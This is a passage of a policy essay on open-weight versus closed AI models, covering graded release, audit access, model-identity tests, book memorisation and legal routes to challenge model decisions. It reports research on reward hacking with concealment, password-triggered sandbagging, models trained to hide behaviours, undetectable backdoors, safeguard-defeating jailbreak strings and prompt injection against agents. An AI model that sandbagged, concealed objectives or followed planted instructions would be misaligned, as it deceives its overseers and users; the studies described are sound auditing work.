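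A useful review of an open-weight model would have to test it both with and without its safeguards. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. A common objection is that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out. That is a fair defence of having safeguards, but it doesn't justify testing a model only with them on.

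Others object that nobody could enforce a ban, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He argues that a ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to use it. To deal with hosts abroad, he proposes cooperating with China, which already works with the United States against child pornography networks and cyber scam centres.

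His reply is more convincing for the largest models. An attacker who downloads Kimi K3 through BitTorrent still needs about 24 expensive chips to run it, and a cloud company could refuse to rent them. An attacker using a model small enough for a gaming computer doesn't need a cloud company. A ban would also restrict the people who obey it, including researchers who might want to find out what makes the model dangerous.

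### Deciding part by part

Supporters of graded release think that much of this dispute rests on a false choice. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system has many parts, and a developer can open each of them to a different degree and to different people.
2. The benefits and dangers depend on the part, on who gets it and on what the model can do.
3. A single rule for the whole system therefore either gives up benefits that carry little risk or accepts risks that bring little benefit.
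4. Developers and governments should decide separately what to open, to whom and when.

Nobel and colleagues work this out for eight components, including the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a company adds to users' requests.

| Component | What openness can offer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Outsiders can run their own safety tests | Open chip designs help rivals get round export controls |
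| Training data | Researchers can see whom the data leaves out | Private or copyrighted material becomes public |
| Source code | Others can check and repeat the training | Foreign rivals build on it |
| Weights | Experts can study how the model reaches its answers | Nobody can recall them, and users can remove safeguards |
| System prompt | Outsiders can spot misguided instructions | Users learn how to get round the instructions |
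| Controls and records | Logs show when and why a system failed | Attackers learn its weak points, and logs expose personal details |
| Applications | Outsiders can see how a product uses the model | Attackers learn how to bypass its filters |
| Labour | Data labellers and engineers can warn of problems early | Standards slip if the workforce grows too fast |

This helps explain the city's fraud flags. The cause might be an instruction in the system prompt to treat missing documents as suspicious, and the logs would show how the model handled each application. The city could give an auditor the prompt and the logs while using a closed model. An open-weight model wouldn't come with either, since the city writes its own prompt and keeps its own logs. Some companies already publish their chatbots' system prompts. Nobel and colleagues name Anthropic and xAI, and say that OpenAI and Google keep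 theirs secret.

Choosing settings is difficult because the components affect one another. An openly documented application gives users little control if it depends on a closed model with hidden rules. Even with only three possible settings per component, there would be 6,561 combinations. Nobel and colleagues accept that policymakers can't predict all the effects and will have to revise their choices. They offer a research agenda but don't recommend particular settings, so their approach gives little help to a regulator who has to decide about a model next month.

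### Tiers of release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, concentrate on who should get the weights. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and propose to match access to demonstrated safety:

- Most models can remain open to everyone.
- If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer lets only verified researchers download it.
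- Other researchers can experiment in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment where they use the model without getting its weights.
- If no form of release is safe, the developer keeps the model back.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to take the lead in setting the thresholds and test methods. At present each company applies its own, and one company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equally dangerous model. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, scored higher on general ability, though Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as skill with weapons.

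They also disagree with people who want every model to be fully open. In their view, publishing training data and code along with the weights can make misuse easier, because it helps people retrain a model for other purposes. So they want research into which components add most to the risk.

Some open-weight developers accept the case for graded release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open-weight models public goods but recognises that release is irreversible. The company proposes thorough safety tests, staged releases and support for defenders.

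### One model in three zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends release. The zone depends on a judgement about where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm.

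To illustrate how this judgement might work, suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 simulated break-ins to computer systems and decides that 40 successes would put the model in the yellow zone and 80 in the red. These numbers are invented, and the framework itself doesn't reduce the judgement to a score.

1. With its safeguards on, the model refuses most requests and completes 5 break-ins. That might be safe enough for a closed service.
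2. Testers then fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker could. It now completes 60. Anyone with the weights could do the same, so the developer has to judge an open release by this result.
3. The testers strip the best existing open-weight model in the same way, and it completes 20. The difference gives a rough idea of the new model's *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If the older model had completed 58, publishing the new one would have added little.
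4. The developer puts the model in the yellow zone. It gives access to vetted security firms, which use the model to find and patch flaws, and later opens an API. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in a similar order.
5. After the patches, the stripped model completes only 30 break-ins. The developer moves it to the green zone and publishes the weights.

If the stripped model had completed 85 break-ins at the second step, it would have been in the red zone. The developer could then have retrained it without the most hazardous material and tested it again. Tse and colleagues consider leaving such material out of training one of the most durable defences available, although users can still give the model the missing information.

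The procedure can fail if real attackers are more skilled than the testers, or if they later build tools that raise the score from 30 to 85. The model would then belong in the red zone, but the developer couldn't recall the weights. Comparing new models with existing ones can also hide risk, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Twenty releases that each add two successful break-ins would take the total from 20 to 60, though none would look dangerous by itself. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

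The framework also leaves out loss-of-control risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes them worse. Amodei would test both open and closed models for alignment problems, so a model could pass under the framework and fail under his proposal.

### Who decides whom to trust

While the imagined model is in the yellow zone, the city can use it only through the API, and its auditor can examine the weights only if somebody approves the request. Graded release therefore gives power to whoever decides whom to trust. They might favour large companies and well-known universities, or exclude researchers who have embarrassed the developer, and a tenants' association would probably have no credentials to offer them.

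Anthropic decided on its own not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required that decision, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. Government control has its own dangers. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the restrictions took the models offline for nearly three weeks. Özcan and colleagues admit that their own approach might eventually leave most of the world without access to some models.

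Supporters can reply that someone, usually the developer, already makes these decisions, and that published rules would be an improvement. Özcan and colleagues point to UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information. Both give sensitive data only to researchers who meet their conditions. Publishing the weights would remove the gatekeeper, but it would give access to attackers as well as auditors.

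AI companies' leaders disagree about who should make the rules. Amodei wants a federal agency, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum led by the United States. Much of the system needed to apply such rules doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed an OpenAI proposal and found that policymakers would still have to create most of what it needs, including threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessments.

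The comparison with medical databases works well for university researchers, who have employers to vouch for them and secure facilities to work in, but less well for community groups. A tenants' association might have to find a university willing to examine the model on its behalf, unless the rules gave it a right to nominate an auditor and appeal against a refusal.

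## What the weights let an inspector find that an API does not

Supporters of public weights and of vetted access both assume that an inspector with the weights will find faults that one using an API would miss. Researchers have tested this by hiding faults in models and asking auditors to find them. The weights helped a lot in some of these tests and very little in others. Some of their clearest benefits do not come from looking inside the model.

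### The argument for deeper access

The best-known argument comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter. Such tests can reveal faults but can't show that a model has none. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

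An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers who did this with open-weight models found strings of apparent gibberish that also defeated the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities that safety training has only hidden, and check what information the model holds internally. For example, an auditor might worry that a model panders to users' politics. If nothing in its internal numbers separates conservative users from liberal ones, that is better evidence of even-handedness than any number of sample conversations.

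Someone can accept Casper and colleagues' whole argument and still want a model to stay closed, because the paper doesn't argue that developers should publish their weights. Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices, or use an interface that runs their code on the model without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests, which an open-weight release usually leaves out.

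*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and examines which tasks need more access. Black-box tests work on models of any design and expose fewer trade secrets. They also show how the system behaves in practice, provided the host gives auditors the same system as everyone else.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The team that had only an API failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.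 But How Much?*

The successful auditors in this game had the training data as well as the weights, so the result, which people often cite as evidence for white-box access, doesn't show how they would have done with a typical open-weight model. One failed team is also a very small sample.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or doing worse on a test than they could. Two of the five models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could read the models' internal numbers and had 160 person-hours, but they classified only one of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

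They had relied too much on transcripts, in which the honest models' habits looked suspicious. They also used probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal numbers for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also flagged the double negatives.

In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance and exposed the one they had missed. However, the same training improved some of the honest models, and the auditors still classified only two of five correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be and so needs to know its true ability more than why it underperformed. Anyone with the weights can do this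 training, while an API customer can do it only if the developer offers fine-tuning.

### Thousands of games with an AI auditor

Human teams can search a model for a given hidden behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could run more than 11,000 investigations. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

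Shenoy, Yang and colleagues later tried another tool on the same models (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026). The tool, an introspection adapter, is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. To build one, they gave hundreds of models known quirks and trained a single adapter to make each model report its own.

| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate | Source |
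|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
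| Adjusting internal numbers to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Best earlier tool that uses internals | Yes | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Introspection adapter | Yes | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |

Most tools that look inside the model did worse than tools that only exchange text with it. For example, one hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the internal tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried helped the agent find it. A text-only tool let the agent make the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to check how the model treated them. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model.

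Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped. On one version of the model, the agent found another behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in only one of 16 runs by chatting. It found the behaviour in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into recognisable concepts, but in 15 by having the model continue raw text.

A chat API is usually not enough for the two best text-based tools, which require control over the raw text that enters the model. This includes the markers that show who is speaking, which the API usually adds itself. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note that some of their own "black-box" methods go beyond standard API access for this reason. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Starting the model's answer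 with words like "My secret is" revealed the secret more effectively than examining the model's internals, although examining the internals also helped.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all of these methods, while a customer of a closed model can use only those its host permits. On AuditBench, ordinary chat and the best text-based tool differ by more than 20 percentage points. Much of what an inspector gains from the weights may therefore come from running the model without the host's restrictions.

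The introspection adapter is the best evidence so far for a method that needs the weights. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% against 53% for the next-best tool, but the current version of AuditBench gives 58.0% for continuing raw text, so the two methods are nearly equal. The adapter also gave a useful hint about the two sandbagging models from the UK game. With it, they reported sandbagging in 33% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for models with other faults. On a copy of the model from Anthropic's game, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 behaviours, including one the model had learned without direct training, while the model reported only two without it. The adapter's output did not identify the objective behind these behaviours.

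All these results come from faults that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that they may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. Researchers usually plant faults through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces in the weights than ordinary training does. If so, the internal tools perform better in these games than they would on natural faults, which makes their modest results more worrying.

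Internal evidence can also mislead people who don't know how to read it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), an AI auditor cited internal evidence more often when it had some, but its reports became less well grounded. It could write a plausible report even from evidence that researchers had shuffled to make it meaningless. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested models trained to translate another model's internal numbers into words. These translator models could recover a secret word that the other model refused to say, but further training on that model could make them stop reporting it. An auditor who relied on such a tool might wrongly clear the model.

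### Which questions need more access

*Pando* (2026) found that when a model explains itself truthfully, asking it questions works at least as well as inspecting its internals. Only some internal methods add anything, and only when the explanations are missing or false. This suggests that access to the weights matters most when the auditor can't trust the model's answers.

Goyal and colleagues tested this more directly by training small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could make and the network's size.

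One audit measured fairness as the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing networks, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the outputs contain everything needed to compare two averages. Checking whether the city's model flags applicants with foreign-sounding names is a similar task, so an auditor could probably do it well through an API with enough queries. The classifiers had only five inputs, though, and the exact figures may not apply to a language model.

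In another audit, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to detect lies by four open-weight language models. They measured the chance that a network rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Networks that learned from 3,000 replies without access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average. With the internal numbers from one layer, they scored 0.92 after learning from just 100 replies and 0.98 after learning from 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing.

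These good scores depended on knowing what kind of lie to expect. With full access and the most data, the networks averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. A real auditor is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of the kind of lie they need to detect.

The third audit tried to catch a developer that submits the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Without internal access, the auditing network scored 0.50 however many queries it made. With full access, its average score rose to about 0.7. More data could not replace access here because a dishonest developer can choose a believable answer much more easily than it can fake all the calculations behind it.

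### Finding out which model an API serves

An inspector who runs downloaded weights knows which model they are testing, while an API customer has to trust the host. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list several ways a host can abuse that trust. It can save money by serving a smaller model or a compressed copy, perhaps for only some requests. It can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Some substitutions have innocent causes, such as heavy demand, but they can still invalidate an audit.

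Simple checks of which model an API is running don't work well. Most models will give their name when asked, but a compressed copy gives the same name, and a hidden instruction can make a model claim to be something else. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell full models from compressed copies by their writing, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a better test. Suppose the city rents a Llama model and wants to know whether the host runs the weights that Meta published:

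1. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the host, ten times each, and gives the same prompts to a trusted copy of the weights.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token. Suppose that two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the host also match at 12, and one from each match at only 9.
3. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both were running the same model, it would be close to zero.
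4. To rule out luck, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the host is probably running something different.

In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, the test typically detected the change 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, and each check cost less than a dollar. The test can't distinguish deliberate cost-cutting from a software error, but a mismatch gives the auditor good reason to ask the host for an explanation.

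Open weights help even people who only use an API, because anyone can get a trusted copy of the model to compare with the service. With a closed model, an auditor can compare the service only with its own earlier answers or with the developer's official API. Comparisons with official APIs have exposed serious problems among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Of 24 models tested from three of the resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Papers that relied on these services may have reported results for the wrong model.

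Hosts that substitute only a few answers are harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test that looks for individual answers the advertised model would be unlikely to write. It wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 7% of the time. When a host replaced one answer in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Cai and colleagues think token probabilities would give auditors stronger evidence, but in March 2025 four of the eleven providers they compared didn't offer them. They also suggest secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, but this would need the host's cooperation.

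Scientists have the same problem when they study closed models. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) warn that changing versions and hidden components, such as filters, can make results unreliable. The service may also not return information an experiment needs, such as the probabilities the model assigned to other answers. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.

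Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is enough to prove that something is possible, because one recorded example is sufficient. Researchers could in principle measure or compare closed models reliably, but only if developers solved the problems of changing versions and hidden components. Researchers can't study the internal workings of closed models at all. Open weights are enough for measurement and comparison, but explaining why a model behaves as it does may also require the training data or code.

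### Testing for memorised text

Authors who want to know whether a model memorised their book have an unusually clear reason to prefer open weights. Suppose a passage is 50 tokens long and, after the words that lead up to it, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The probability that it produces the whole passage word for word is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515, or about 0.5%

Someone with the weights can calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage from a book without generating any text. They run the passage through the model once, read off the probability of each correct token and multiply them. Someone with a text-only API has to keep requesting the passage until it appears, which takes about 194 attempts on average if the probability is 0.00515. Some APIs return probabilities, but usually only for tokens the model generated, which may not be the ones in the book.

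*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to 200 books and 14 models. It tested a passage every ten characters through each book and counted the passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 calculations. Looking for passages at that threshold by sampling would take an auditor about a thousand attempts per passage, or 27 million in total.

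Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Cooper and colleagues produced a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* novel by giving the model only the first few words of the first chapter. This result contradicts developers who claim in copyright cases that models store only general patterns, but it also makes it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a model may have memorised one author's book and not another's.

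Researchers have also extracted books from closed models. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), they recovered 97.5% of the same *Harry Potter* novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The longest unbroken passage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words. An author can therefore prove copying through an API if the model reproduces the text.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The same researchers recovered only 4.0% of the novel from GPT-4.1. That model may have memorised less, or its safeguards may have stopped it from continuing the text. With the weights, an author could directly measure the probabilities the model assigns to the novel's text and leave out any filters the host had added.

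### What an inspector can miss even with the weights

Developers who publish weights don't necessarily disclose more about what the weights don't show, such as the training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they reveal about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM, which publishes weights, came first with 95. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open-weight models are among the most widely used, revealed little about how they built those models.

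An inspector can also miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves that a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide one from any practical test. Its first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The trainer adds a part to the model that checks each input for a valid signature and changes the decision if it finds one. If the city's model had such a backdoor, an accomplice could slightly alter an application to carry a valid signature, and the model would approve it. An auditor with black-box access could find the backdoor only by forging a signature, which is practically impossible. With the weights, the auditor might notice the part that checks signatures.

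Their second method also defeats white-box inspection. Some simple kinds of neural network start from random numbers, and a dishonest trainer can choose numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Even an inspector with the weights and the training data can't detect the pattern, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A repeatable training run like OPEN-1B's would make the trick harder, because it generates its random numbers by a fixed rule. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that this method works on large language models, but their result means that no practical inspection method can guarantee that every possible network is free of backdoors.

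### How regulators get access

A regulator doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloaded models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It ran them on its own servers, so DeepSeek could neither recognise the testers nor change the models during the tests. CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

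CAISI mainly tested how the models behaved, so it benefited more from having a fixed copy than from looking inside them. It works for a government that competes with China, which is a reason to check its choice of tests. Other laboratories can do that by downloading the same weights. CAISI's results don't necessarily apply to DeepSeek's own app.

To inspect the weights of a closed model, a regulator needs legal powers or the developer's consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law, or if the model may pose risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses. This could give the Commission's experts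 much deeper access than the public has, but a tenants' association or a university laboratory can't use Article 92 to demand it.

The UK's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements to test closed models, sometimes before release. CAISI also has agreements with American developers. Testing before release can reveal problems before the public gets a model, which an inspector who has to wait for downloadable weights can't do. But the developer can negotiate the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that outsiders rarely see the contracts for this kind of access, and that developers can strongly influence what assessors examine, when they do it and what they publish.

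Outside investigators' access to a closed model can be narrow. In what Goyal and colleagues describe as the only outside investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could look into seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report. Open weights would have let them run the model, but they would still have needed OpenAI's logs to learn what its agents had done.

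*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody has a complete view of a complex AI system. A company's own staff have the deepest technical access, but users and outside researchers often see problems that don't appear in controlled tests. It also says that competition is making companies more restrictive about what they share.

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, safety decisions and internal use of AI. Many of the lead author's proposals would create work for organisations like his own, AVERI, which promotes such audits. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second gives auditors more non-public information and covers more of the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At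 the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

An audit of this kind can cover things that no download includes, such as whether managers ignored a warning or whether a company uses a dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a shortened report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An outsider who doubted the conclusions could not repeat the audit the way they could repeat a test of an open-weight model.

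## Whether people can challenge a model and get it changed

After people find a fault in a model, someone still has to get the right organisation to act, and the right organisation depends on the complaint. People can dispute one decision about themselves, press for a change in how a model treats everyone, or make their own version of it. Only making their own version strictly requires the weights, though the weights can also help someone dispute a decision or prove that a model behaves badly.

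### The right to an explanation

Suppose the city refuses a woman's benefit claim after its model sends her application to the fraud investigator. If she lives in the EU, two laws may help her find out why.

The older one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. One exception lets a country authorise automated benefit decisions by law, provided the law includes suitable safeguards. Another article entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

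The city might reply that Article 22 doesn't apply, because a caseworker signed the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in 2023, when it ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA could make a "decision" by calculating a score, if lenders relied heavily on it. A fraud flag that caseworkers nearly always follow might also count as a decision. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that an explanation must tell people intelligibly how their data led to the result. It ruled that a mathematical formula isn't enough, so giving people a model's weights presumably wouldn't be enough either.

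The newer right, in *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, so the woman would ask the city and not the model's developer. The article covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing claims for public benefits.

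It is unclear when she can use this right. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the European Union amended the Act that summer, and the rules that classify systems like the city's as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. A city could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until the December 2027 date. If it was already using the system by then and doesn't change the design significantly, it may have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

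The delay also affects the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. For now, the woman might have a right to ask about the model, but nobody would have to tell her that it exists. An explanation alone doesn't oblige the city to pay her. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks the EU for guidelines that would tie explanations to enforcement and redress.

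### Rerunning a refused claim

To dispute the city's explanation, her lawyer might hire an expert to repeat the model's part of the decision. Open weights supply only one of the several things the expert would need.

| What the expert needs | Who has it if the city runs downloaded weights | Who has it if the city uses a closed API |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the weights | The city, and anyone else who kept a copy | The developer, if it kept them |
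| The system prompt and the text of her application | The city | The city |
| Settings, such as how randomly the software picks words | The city | The city and the developer |
| Any filters around the model | The city | The city and the developer |
| The caseworker's notes | The city | The city |

Say the city saved everything and uses downloaded weights. The expert runs the application again and finds that the model scores "investigated" at 2, "paid" at 1 and "returned" at 0, which gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The expert then deletes the system prompt's instruction to treat missing payslips as suspicious. The score for "investigated" falls to 0.5, which lowers its probability to 31% and raises the probability of "paid" to 51%. The woman can now argue that the city flagged her over a missing payslip, for which she may have an innocent explanation.

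If the software picks words at random, the expert also needs the starting value of its random number generator to reproduce the exact answer. But the probabilities are useful without it. If the probability of "investigated" had been only 9%, the same application would have avoided the flag about 91% of the time, and she could call the decision arbitrary.

If the city had used a closed model and the developer had retired it before her appeal, her expert could test only its successor. Whether the successor flagged or cleared her, the result wouldn't prove whether the old model had been right. The developer might still have the old weights. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. But she would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to have anyone run the old model.

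In both cases she depends on the city's records. If the city never saved the prompt, she can't tell from the downloaded weights why it flagged her. If the city did save it, she may find the payslip instruction by reading the prompt, even though nobody can run the model any more. A court can also rule against a government partly because of its secrecy. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the state would not disclose how it assessed people's risk.

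Other organisations might get further than a single applicant. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises it, but many of those documents aren't required until the high-risk rules apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that consumer organisations can now also bring collective actions under the Act. These actions will probably help bank customers more than people applying for benefits, whose dispute is with a public authority.

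### Reporting flaws in closed models

A tenants' association may instead want the model to stop flagging a whole group of people. The city can correct the fault if it is in the city's prompt, but only the developer can correct a fault in a closed model.

The association could report it as security researchers report software bugs. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print memorised text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI decided how to respond, and ChatGPT began to block such requests.

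Testers who look for such flaws risk breaking a company's terms of service. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", either of which could describe an audit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, asked companies to promise that they would not sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) added proposals for broad disclosure programmes and a shared system for passing on reports. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a report to a single developer can leave the others exposed.

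Companies have been more willing to pay for reports of security flaws than for reports of other faults. OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded complaints about the content of the model's answers. In a 2025 talk, also called *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre said that Google alone had paid $12 million in a year to people who found flaws in its software. For most AI flaws, he said, there was no reward, legal protection or proper reporting system. A tenants' association that found a bias against its members would probably have to send an email, with no assurance of a response.

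A tester who runs a private copy of an open-weight model has no account that the developer can suspend, but access to the weights doesn't make the developer act on the tester's report.

### Public input into a model's rules

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting rules matched Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's rules. In tests, it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's rules and was about as capable.

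The experimental model never became a product, but Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3 in 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed the document in response to some disagreements it found persuasive and rejected other changes, including looser limits on tailored political content. There may be good reasons to reject a popular proposal, particularly one that could help people manipulate voters, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and the people it surveyed couldn't appeal.

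### Publicity

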